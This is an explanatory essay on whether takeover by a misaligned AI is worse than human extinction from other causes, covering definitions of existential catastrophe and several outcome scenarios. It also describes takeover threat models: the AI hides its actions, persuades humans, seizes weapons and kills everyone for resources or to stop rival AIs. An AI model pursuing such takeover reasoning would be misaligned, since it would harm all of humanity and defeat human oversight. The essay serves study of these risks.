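# Whether Takeover by Misaligned AI Is Worse than Human Extinction from Other Causes

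## The two catastrophes and the three ways they can differ

AI takeover and human extinction from other causes are both existential risks, meaning events that could end humanity or ruin its long-term prospects, and people often mention them together. In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence with goals its makers did not intend seizes permanent control of the world. In human extinction from another cause, a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid kills everyone. Humans lose control over the future in both cases. But a pandemic that kills everyone leaves nobody in charge, whereas a takeover leaves an AI in control of the planet, and it may go on to use whatever else it can reach.

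The AI's presence after a takeover could make the outcome better or worse than extinction from other causes. The AI might spare some of the people alive at the time, or build a civilisation whose members have good lives, and then takeover would be the lesser disaster. It might instead fill a large part of the universe with things of no worth to anyone, in places where some other civilisation would have flourished, and then even a pandemic with no survivors would have been preferable. Few people have settled intuitions about these trade-offs. Judging which catastrophe is worse depends on guesses about AI motives and alien life as much as on moral theory.

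The best-known public text leaves the ranking open. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both the statement and the press release's headline, which puts the AI risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", concern how much effort the world should spend on prevention. That depends on how likely an event is and how easily people can avert it, as well as on how bad it would be. Someone could therefore sign the statement while believing that extinction caused by AI would be far worse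 than extinction by nuclear war, or a good deal less bad. The statement also does not cover a takeover that humans survive. The Center kept it short to open up discussion, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

The word "extinction" also has more than one meaning. Twelve days after the statement appeared, the philosopher Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguished three. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out for good. Final extinction happens when the species dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres points out that an AI that kills everyone is itself a successor, so it causes terminal extinction without causing final extinction. If the AI then only makes paperclips, the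 result is normative extinction. Torres used these terms polemically, to argue that many notable signatories care less about the human species than about having the right sort of heirs. The terms are useful even if one rejects that view of the signatories, because two people who both fear "extinction" may fear quite different worlds.

### What counts as misalignment, takeover and extinction

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. This definition is close to two others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system misaligned when it pursues unintended objectives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that Bengio chaired, defines misalignment as a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with the intentions of both developers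 and users.

Other writers define misalignment by the quality of an AI's goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) connects fears of takeover with one such sense of the word, in which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. This definition would be awkward for ranking the two catastrophes. If "misaligned" simply meant "has bad goals", the badness of the AI's future would follow from the meaning of the word, and much of the dispute would be settled before anyone looked at the evidence. The definition by intention leaves open whether an AI with goals its makers would reject could still produce something of value.

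AI takeover means that misaligned AI gains permanent control over the future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition, in which AIs that egregiously go against their developer's intentions, and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power. It excludes cases in which AIs acquire that power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deal, and futures in which digital post-humans, such as emulations of human brains, hold an appreciable share. Both exclusions seem sensible, because handing over power by agreement, or sharing it with copies of human minds, raises different questions from losing it to AIs with foreign aims.

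Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", the phrase in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive form of loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems out of competitive pressure or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Such disruption could be a catastrophe, but it would not put an AI in power with plans for the galaxy, which is what makes takeover difficult to compare with extinction.

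Extinction without successors means that every human dies from a non-AI cause and no human-made mind remains. It is Torres's final extinction with AI excluded as a cause. The definition requires that no human-made mind remain because, if a plague killed everyone but left behind AI systems able to maintain themselves, humanity would have successors of a kind, and the outcome would resemble a takeover in many respects.

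In principle an AI could also kill everyone and then break down, which would leave a world much like the one after a plague. There is some reason to think this unlikely. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on how an AI might actually bring about extinction, and described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team concluded that the AI would need four things:

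- an objective that requires extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it.

The last item is on the list because the AI would have to keep acting after society began to collapse, in order to reach the survivors. If the team is right, an AI that can wipe out humanity would almost certainly be able to outlive it.

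### Four outcomes

The two catastrophes can end in many ways, and four simplified outcomes cover most of what the literature argues about.

1. Everyone dies and nothing replaces humanity. This is extinction without successors.
2. Everyone dies and an AI with worthless goals expands through space. The stock example is an AI that turns all the matter it can get into paperclips.
3. Everyone dies and the AI's civilisation consists of beings who live worthwhile lives.
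4. The AI rules and some humans survive.

In outcome 1, "nothing" means nothing that humans made. Other animals would probably remain, and a species descended from them might build a technological civilisation. That possibility matters a good deal for the ranking.

Outcome 2 is the clearest case of an expansionist takeover, after which the AI spreads beyond the solar system and uses the matter and energy it reaches. A takeover need not be expansionist, since an AI might want only to run Earth. It would then leave other star systems to anyone else who might reach them, and its rule would differ from extinction only in what happened on Earth.

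Outcome 3 requires that an AI can be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Torres quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked forward to humanity's displacement by its "own artificial progeny", and the philosopher Derek Shiller, who offered a speculative argument for replacing the species with artificial creatures that have better lives. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza has suggested that if humans faced extinction, humanoid robots that learned to imitate their salient characteristics might preserve human value and hand it down. All three have in mind successors that people create on purpose and, in Lavazza's case, choose with care. A takeover would produce worthwhile successors by luck, so it gives less reason for optimism.

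Outcome 4 is more plausible than it may sound. The Redwood Research author guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, in expectation, and would cause literal extinction in only about a quarter of cases, mainly because keeping humans alive would use almost none of the resources of an AI that controlled many galaxies. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. One reader replied that he could not put the chance of the AI caring even a little above 10 to 15 per cent, which would make outcomes 2 and 3 much more likely than outcome 4. Both sets of numbers are guesses, but they show that "takeover" and "everyone dies" are separate claims, so anyone who ranks takeover against extinction has to average over futures with and without survivors.

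Human survival also doesn't determine what the AI does elsewhere. It could keep a few million people alive on Earth and turn the rest of the galaxy into paperclips, so outcome 4 can look like outcome 2 everywhere except on Earth. According to the Redwood notes, a takeover would probably make the future much less good even if nobody died, because the resources of space would be put to worse use.

### Where the outcomes differ

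The most familiar of the three differences is the fate of life on Earth. This includes how many people die and how, what sort of life any survivors have, whether they still govern themselves, and what happens to animals and ecosystems. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a takeover would be an ethical catastrophe partly because humanity would lose control over its own future. Survivors would suffer that harm however kindly the AI treated them, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to be ruled.

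The outcomes also differ in the value of what the AI does with the resources it takes. Let *m* be the expected value (the average weighted by probability) that a misaligned AI creates per unit of resources, on a scale where a good human-led future counts as 1 and an empty region of space as 0. An AI that made only paperclips would put *m* at 0, and a flourishing AI civilisation might bring it close to 1. It can also fall below 0. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, writing from a broadly utilitarian standpoint in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, worry that an expanding AI might create many digital minds as tools and care nothing for their welfare. If those minds suffered, the AI's universe would be worse than an empty one.

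Setting the top of the scale at a good human-led future is convenient, but it hides a disagreement about whether a human-led future would be good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of what would happen if present-day humanity spread through space along with its animals. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. People who expect a human-led future to be bad will want a different scale, since they don't think losing that future would be bad.

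The remaining question is who else would have used the space that the AI occupies. This question only makes sense because that space is limited. The universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede so fast that no probe launched from Earth could ever catch them. The region within that distance is the reachable universe. If humans died out without successors, it might not stay empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that another species could evolve and build a civilisation during the hundreds of millions of years for which Earth stays habitable, and that extraterrestrials could settle more of this corner of the universe than they would have with humans in it.

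Two quantities describe that possibility. The inherited share, *s*, is the fraction of the space an Earth-based civilisation would have settled that others would settle if humans died out. An *s* of 0 means that nobody else ever comes, and an *s* of 1 means that others eventually fill all of it. Others' value, *a*, is the expected value they would create per unit of resources, on the same scale as *m*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suspect that *a* is lower than the human figure, because the values people would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and brain structure. They admit that they can only guess whether aliens would be more or less compassionate than humans.

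An expanding AI displaces the newcomers as well as humanity, so the comparison in space depends on whether the AI does better or worse with its territory than the newcomers would have done with their share of it. Torres attributes to many notable signatories the view that leaving the world to a badly designed AI would be "just as catastrophic" as dying out with no successors. This is true of outcomes 1 and 2 if *s* is 0, because the total value is then the same whether space holds worthless things or stays empty. The two outcomes differ in value if there is a fair chance that somebody else would have come and done something worthwhile.

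### How bad and how likely

The comparison assumes that each event has happened, so either everyone has died or the AI has won. How likely each event is is a separate question, which matters only when deciding what to do. The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because the nuclear wars and pandemics that most people picture would not cause extinction. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, although one estimate he cites puts the deaths from a war between Russia and the United States above five billion. He knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path to extinction by a natural pandemic. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A war that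 kills five billion people leaves some three billion others with a future, so comparing that war with a takeover is different from comparing extinction with a takeover.

Estimates of how likely these catastrophes are vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, puts the chance of extinction in the next century at one in ten from unaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics, while two other researchers call the chance of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low". He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which, depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent probability to advanced AI causing human extinction or an equally bad outcome. That question combines outcomes that a ranking has to separate, so the survey shows how worried the respondents were but not which outcome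 they thought worse.

Which catastrophe is worse matters for policy because racing to build advanced AI might sooner produce tools that protect people from pandemics and war but also raise the chance of a takeover, while a pause would do the reverse. The worse someone thinks takeover is compared with extinction, the more risk from pandemics and war they have reason to accept in exchange for a smaller risk from AI.

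## Do definitions of existential catastrophe treat takeover and extinction as equal?

Most definitions of "existential catastrophe" cover both a war that kills everyone and a takeover by an AI that fills space with paperclips, so the term gives little help in comparing the two. The definitions are less clear about an AI that kills everyone and then builds a civilisation whose members have worthwhile lives. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends largely on who belongs to "humanity", a word that the main authors use to include much more than *Homo sapiens*. None of the definitions implies that takeover and extinction are equally bad, though one influential paper comes close to saying so.

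### Who counts as humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used it for any risk whose bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted the possible disasters into four groups:

- bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster;
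- crunches, in which humans live on but never develop into a more advanced, "posthuman" form;
- shrieks, in which some posthuman form does arise but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable;
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

Bostrom classes extinction without successors as a bang, but he lists takeover by misaligned AI under both bangs and shrieks. The bang is "badly programmed superintelligence", in which a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The shriek is "flawed superintelligence", which takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. The two categories overlap because a bang requires intelligent life from Earth to die out, and the machine might itself count as such life. If it does, the event can only be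 a shriek, and otherwise it is a bang, like nuclear war.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, removed most of this ambiguity. He defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and suggests in a note that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An AI able to seize the world would presumably qualify. He also replaced the four groups with new ones. In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, which is something close to the greatest feasible control over nature. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that achieves only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

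On these terms, a paperclip-making AI that has killed every human has caused a flawed realisation, not human extinction. In a very similar example of Bostrom's, machines without consciousness replace biological minds, and the future is rich and capable but arguably has nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. If the AI's civilisation instead achieved a large part of what was possible, there would be no existential catastrophe, even though everyone now alive would be dead. Bostrom's reason for the broad reading is that the biological concept of a species probably doesn't match what people have reason to value. His illustration, however, is a humanity that evolves or modifies itself into something new, and someone can accept that kind of change while still objecting to successors that kill their predecessors.

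*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that writers more often use "existential risk" more narrowly, for scenarios in which the human species dies out, citing the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. Under that definition, it makes no difference whether an AI or a virus causes the extinction, or what the AI does afterwards. A takeover that left a few million people alive wouldn't qualify, even if they had completely lost control of their future.

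Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or becoming permanently locked into a failed world. "Humanity's potential" sounds narrower than Bostrom's phrase, since an AI that killed everyone would not normally count as part of humanity. But Ord says that "humanity" should include any "new kinds of moral agents" that humans give rise to. His explanation is quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research group Convergence Analysis. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accordingly calls the two definitions essentially equivalent.

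Bostrom's and Ord's definitions treat takeover and extinction as equal for most purposes, but they differ slightly on who counts as part of humanity, and this matters for some takeovers. Bostrom's test is the ability to build up science and culture. Ord's is moral agency, and he focuses on humans because they are the only known beings who respond to moral reasons and arguments. A paperclip maximiser might be very good at science and unmoved by any moral argument, so it would count as part of humanity for Bostrom but not for Ord. Both would still call its victory an existential catastrophe. The difference matters more if the AI's civilisation consists of beings who live happily but never ask whether what they do is right. Bostrom could count that as a success if the lives were good enough. Ord would have more trouble doing so, because the capacity to work out what is best and act on it would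 be gone, although he also allows that the welfare of beings who aren't moral agents has value.

Greaves uses a different test, sentience. She starts by defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then revises the definition. Humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction counts. Replacement by another species or by AI need not be a catastrophe either, if the replacements have intelligence and a high degree of sentience, which she thinks are what make humans special. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Because this definition requires sentience, takeover by the paperclip AI counts as extinction if the AI feels nothing, just as a pandemic with no survivors does. She adds in a footnote that such a takeover need not be a catastrophe if the AI creates large numbers of other beings with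 good lives.

Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction: terminal (the human species ends, with or without successors), final (it ends and leaves no successors), and normative (its successors lack something they ought to have). Bostrom's extinction class is final extinction that comes too early, and he files normative extinction under flawed realisation. Greaves's simple definition combines final extinction with the best-known case of normative extinction, in which the successors lack consciousness. None of the three authors treats terminal extinction as a catastrophe in its own right, so their definitions leave out much of what matters to someone who thinks the end of the human species is terrible even if admirable heirs replace it.

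### How much has to be lost

A definition that includes events other than extinction needs some standard for how large a loss qualifies. Bostrom requires the loss of potential to be permanent and drastic. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, found this hard to apply to a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Excluding the takeover would leave out exactly the sort of event that people should strive to avoid, but if it counts and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss wasn't permanent. They argue that this problem arises because potential comes in degrees, and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about.

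This version works quite well for an AI takeover with survivors. If humans lose control but keep a small chance of regaining it, the takeover destroys most of the expected value. If the AI later kills them, or removes their last chance of regaining control, most of the remaining expected value is lost, which is another existential catastrophe. If humans regain control, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the recovery an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves much more expected value than before.

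A definition based on potential can give a different answer. In a note, Ord considers treating potential as the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves objects that, on this reading, a dictatorship with about a 1 per cent chance of falling would destroy no potential, because the best future would still be possible. The same would hold for an AI takeover that left humans a 1 per cent chance of regaining control, while a pandemic that killed everyone would count as a total loss. She concludes that the sensible measure of potential is expected value, in which case the word "potential" adds nothing.

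Greaves's own definition also measures losses by expected value, and she is explicit about the yardstick. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event *C* is then an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E<sub>C</sub>(V) > α × [E(V) − E<sub>X</sub>(V)]

where E(V) is the expected value of the world as things stand, E<sub>C</sub>(V) is its expected value if *C* happened, E<sub>X</sub>(V) is its expected value after painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Her final version adds that the loss must be permanent.

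Suppose the world as it stands has an expected value of 100, and that after extinction it would be worth 20, because other species would eventually settle some of the space. Humanity's future is then worth 80, and extinction loses all of it. An AI that fills the same space with paperclips leaves a world worth 0, so its takeover loses 100, or 125 per cent of the value of humanity's future. A takeover that leads to an AI civilisation worth 40 loses 60, or 75 per cent, which is a catastrophe if the threshold is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. The formula therefore ranks outcomes by how much value they lose. But the definition uses the size of a loss only to decide whether it passes the threshold, so all losses well past the threshold count the same.

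Whether extinction qualifies as an existential catastrophe can depend on which value a definition counts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord refer to a large fraction of expected value, which in this example means a fraction of all 100 units. Extinction would lose only 80 per cent of that, so with a 90 per cent threshold the death of every human would not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by leaving out value that has nothing to do with whether humanity continues, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet. The Convergence Analysis post also rejects definitions based on all the value in the universe, for the same reason. It accepts the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might not be very bad, if other moral agents made good use of the resources humans would have used. Its author doubts that this should much affect how strongly people value reducing existential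 risk. That seems reasonable for the general case for prevention, but the other agents are harder to set aside when comparing extinction with takeover, because an expanding AI would deny them the room that extinction leaves.

Greaves also asks what it means for an event to bring about a loss. In her example, AI technology has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If the public then discovers the truth, expectations for the future collapse. A definition that compared expectations before and after the news would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves instead asks what the future would be like if the event happened, with its causes held fixed. Finding out that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery causes no loss and the takeover is the catastrophe. This method is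 called counterfactual imaging. It moves the probability of each possible world without the event to the worlds that would have resulted had the event occurred. An AI could plausibly gain control before anyone noticed, and on this account the catastrophe would happen when it gained control.

The table sets out how the definitions apply to the four outcomes from the previous section.

| Definition | Everyone dies, no successors | Everyone dies, worthless AI expands | Everyone dies, AI civilisation has worthwhile lives | AI rules, some humans survive |
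|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, a bang | Yes, a bang or a shriek | Only if it achieves a narrow part of what is possible | Yes, unless the AI makes good use of the future |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, human extinction | Yes, flawed realisation | Only if it achieves a small part of the possible value | Yes, unless the AI makes good use of the future |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Yes, unless others would replace most of the value | Yes | Only if a large fraction of expected value is gone | Depends on the expected loss |
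| Ord | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if the successors are moral agents | Yes, if there is no way back to a good future |
| Greaves | Yes, and it sets the yardstick | Yes | Only if the loss approaches that from extinction | Depends on the expected loss |

### From losing power to existential catastrophe

The last two columns matter because many arguments about AI risk stop at humans losing power, and need another step to reach existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes this step explicit. The fifth of his six premises is that power-seeking AI systems end up disempowering roughly all of humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which he gives a probability of 95 per cent, conditional on the other five.

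The main argument for a number that high is that nobody would have chosen the AI's goals. If people hand the future to carefully designed successors, they have at least tried to make it good, whereas a future under an AI that seized power against its makers' wishes would be good only by luck. The remaining 5 per cent has to cover cases in which the future is good anyway, for instance because the AI's civilisation is valuable in itself or because the AI treats the survivors well and uses the rest of space for something worthwhile. A reader who thinks such cases are more likely, perhaps because AI systems learn from human writing, has reason to choose a lower number.

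The meaning of Carlsmith's 95 per cent also depends on the definition. Suppose a takeover had a 30 per cent chance of leading to a civilisation as good as a human one and a 70 per cent chance of leading to nothing of value, with nobody else around to use the space. Under what Greaves calls an ex post definition, an event is a catastrophe only if the value is in fact lost, so the takeover has a 70 per cent chance of being one. Under a definition based on expected value, the takeover destroys 70 per cent of the value, so it is certainly an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 50 per cent and certainly not one if the threshold is 90 per cent. Carlsmith's figure fits the ex post reading more naturally. On either reading, it is the probability that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, and someone could accept it while believing that extinction by pandemic would be much worse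 than takeover, or much less bad.

### Belonging to the same category

Two events can both be existential catastrophes even if one is far worse than the other. Some confusion on this point may go back to Bostrom, who wrote in 2013 that stagnation, flawed realisation and ruination are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction because they could entail similarly enormous losses of expected value. This is the closest any of these definitional papers comes to ranking takeover and extinction as equal. It is a claim about rough magnitude, and the same paper contains several reasons not to read it as more than that.

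Bostrom's chart of risks has two axes. Scope runs from a single person up to "pan-generational", meaning almost all future generations, and severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing". An existential risk is at least pan-generational and at least crushing. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that both axes could go further, though he sets these possibilities aside. A disaster could have cosmic scope if it destroyed the ability of everything in our future light cone (the region that a signal sent from here could reach) to produce intelligent or self-aware beings, and it could have hellish severity if there are conditions much worse than death. Extinction without successors reaches neither extreme, but an AI that used all the matter within reach could have something close to cosmic scope, and one that filled its territory with suffering minds would be hellish as well.

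Bostrom also points out that one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. This implies that existential catastrophes are not all equally bad.

The paper's estimates show how different existential catastrophes can be from one another. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives are still to come. If humanity's descendants spread through space and run minds on computers, Bostrom's lower estimate is 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. If a misaligned AI left people the Earth and filled everything else with paperclips, those 10<sup>16</sup> lives might all be good, but they would be only one part in 10<sup>36</sup> of what was possible. A total utilitarian would therefore count this outcome as an existential catastrophe almost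 as bad as extinction. Most people would see a very large difference between a billion years of flourishing on one planet and the death of everyone they know.

An event can also be as bad as extinction without counting as an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century. They live in unrelieved torment and leave no descendants, and the world then returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss could equal that of extinction, but her preferred definition excludes the case because the damage isn't permanent. She considers such an event unrealistic and wants a term that draws attention to the cases people actually fear, in which the loss extends across the whole future.

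Using extinction as the benchmark is also open to dispute. Greaves notes that some people don't think premature extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. They may hold a person-affecting view, give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or believe that the world would be better without humans because of the harm they do to other animals. For these people, "about as bad as extinction" doesn't describe a disaster. Greaves expects that they would still want a word for events they would regard as terrible, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. Anyone with these views thinks some kinds of takeover are worse than extinction, even if a definition of existential catastrophe covers both.

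### Treating outcomes as all or nothing

Bostrom's maxipok rule tells people who care impersonally about humankind to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that the rule depends on the assumption that every future is either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. If that were true, sorting futures only by whether they contain an existential catastrophe would lose little information. According to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the essay from the research organisation Forethought, the assumption is wrong because values, institutions and distributions of power could become permanent in the coming century. People could influence which ones do, and when, and so improve the long-term future substantially without making an existential catastrophe any less likely.

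The argument builds on a series of essays from the previous year. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, recommends work on improving the futures in which humanity survives, alongside work on survival. His reason, given in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), is that even if humanity survives, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of what was possible. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching a near-ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and visible and the ship's navigation is good. If near-ideal futures are a small target, a human-led civilisation could miss them too, and a takeover would then destroy less than a comparison with an ideal future suggests.

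These essays are mostly about differences among the better futures. MacAskill's description of the usual goal of future-oriented altruists lists avoiding permanent disempowerment by "valueless AIs" alongside survival, much as Bostrom would. But a similar complaint applies to the worst futures. If *s* and *a* are large enough, an empty Earth might be followed by a civilisation worth a good deal, and calling both extinction and a paperclip AI "near-worthless" would hide a real difference between them. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues more generally that assumptions that began as rules of thumb have become fixed in the terms and discourage people from estimating expected value.

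The category of existential catastrophe has a decent defence. In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter argued that most of the lasting changes MacAskill and Assadi have in mind, those that predictably move the world away from the best outcomes, would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been, so they would already count as existential catastrophes. The commenter admits exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that does good things with its half and one that doesn't, but thinks the category could still guide many decisions. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, useful because altruistic effort is scarce and shouldn't go to projects that achieve much less. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the various definitions agree most of the time, and they recommend "extinction risk" wherever that is what people mean.

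This defence works when the choice is between reducing an existential risk and spending the same money on something else, but it works less well when reducing one existential risk increases another. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction by two percentage points and raise the chance of an AI takeover by one. The policy satisfies maxipok because the total chance of catastrophe falls by one percentage point. But if a takeover is more than twice as bad as extinction, the policy makes the expected future worse.

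## What each catastrophe would do to people and other life on Earth

Extinction without successors, by definition, kills everyone alive at the time. A takeover might kill all of them, most of them or almost none, depending on the AI's goals and what it would have to give up to spare them. Researchers doubt that a nuclear war or pandemic would wipe out humanity, in large part because neither has aims that would lead it to seek out the last survivors.

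### How nuclear war and pandemics kill

In a nuclear war, blast, heat and radiation kill people near the targets, and burning cities send soot into the sky. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study requested by the US Congress, describes what could follow. Soot in the lower atmosphere falls or washes out fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years and block sunlight, cooling the land rapidly and the oceans more slowly. The cooling could last for decades after the smoke has gone. Nitrogen oxides and smoke would also thin the ozone layer and let more ultraviolet light through. Crops could fail in countries that had no part in the war.

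Nobody knows how bad the effects of a nuclear war would be. The largest of the Academies' scenarios involves 2,000 warheads, and the committee considers it more realistic to assume that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee did no modelling of its own, and it warns that uncertainty builds up at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how high the smoke would rise. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, one team of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, while another expects much less soot and milder effects.

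Even pessimistic estimates of nuclear war leave billions alive. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND considered a case worse than any likely war between states, in which an AI fired all of the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 in total. Vermeer reports in Scientific American that even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all of the world's usable farmland. The team expected some people to survive and possibly rebuild the species.

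To cause human extinction, a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it reached. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population. The worst case ÓhÉigeartaigh cites is the epidemics European colonists brought to the Americas, which by one estimate killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population.

Engineered diseases are a more serious threat, because someone could design them to be deadly and hard to notice. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from the literature. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease spreads so fast that law enforcement and supplies of food, water and power break down. In a "stealth" pandemic, an infection with a long incubation period spreads to most of humanity before anyone has symptoms. Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill almost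 everyone it infected. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening.

Both scenarios could lead to the collapse of civilisation, which is different from extinction. In a collapse, people lose their governments, industry and trade, and a large share of them may die, but the survivors can have children. Their descendants might rebuild, although they would be vulnerable while they did. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that lacks the resources to deflect an asteroid. He still thinks extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several disasters combined.

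If a non-AI cause did kill everyone, it would more likely be an engineered pathogen, perhaps combined with something else, than a nuclear war of the familiar kind. Another candidate is "mirror bacteria", hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because they would probably evade predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Vermeer's team also found that a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable for humans. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, but someone would have to make the gases deliberately and not be stopped.

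### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. The Existential Risk Observatory objected, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI could win in a similar way, then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. One reader replied that losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and that RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods that could cause extinction. That is true of the weapons, but a remote island is a good refuge from a virus mainly because nobody is trying to reach it, and an AI that ruled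 the planet could keep trying indefinitely.

This shows that an AI in control could cause extinction, but not that it would have a reason to. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life, and that can achieve its goals better with more resources. He argues that such an AI would kill everyone, for several independent reasons.

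One reason is that plants, animals and people contain a lot of energy. An AI that burned them as fuel could think, build and launch space probes sooner, and so reach more galaxies before they recede too far. The Sun contains vastly more energy than the biosphere, but Soares points out that the AI could use both. It would use any source that yields more energy than it takes to collect. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze, so people would die even if the AI never touched them.

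A misaligned AI might also kill people to prevent them from creating a rival. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could endanger the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them from ever building one.

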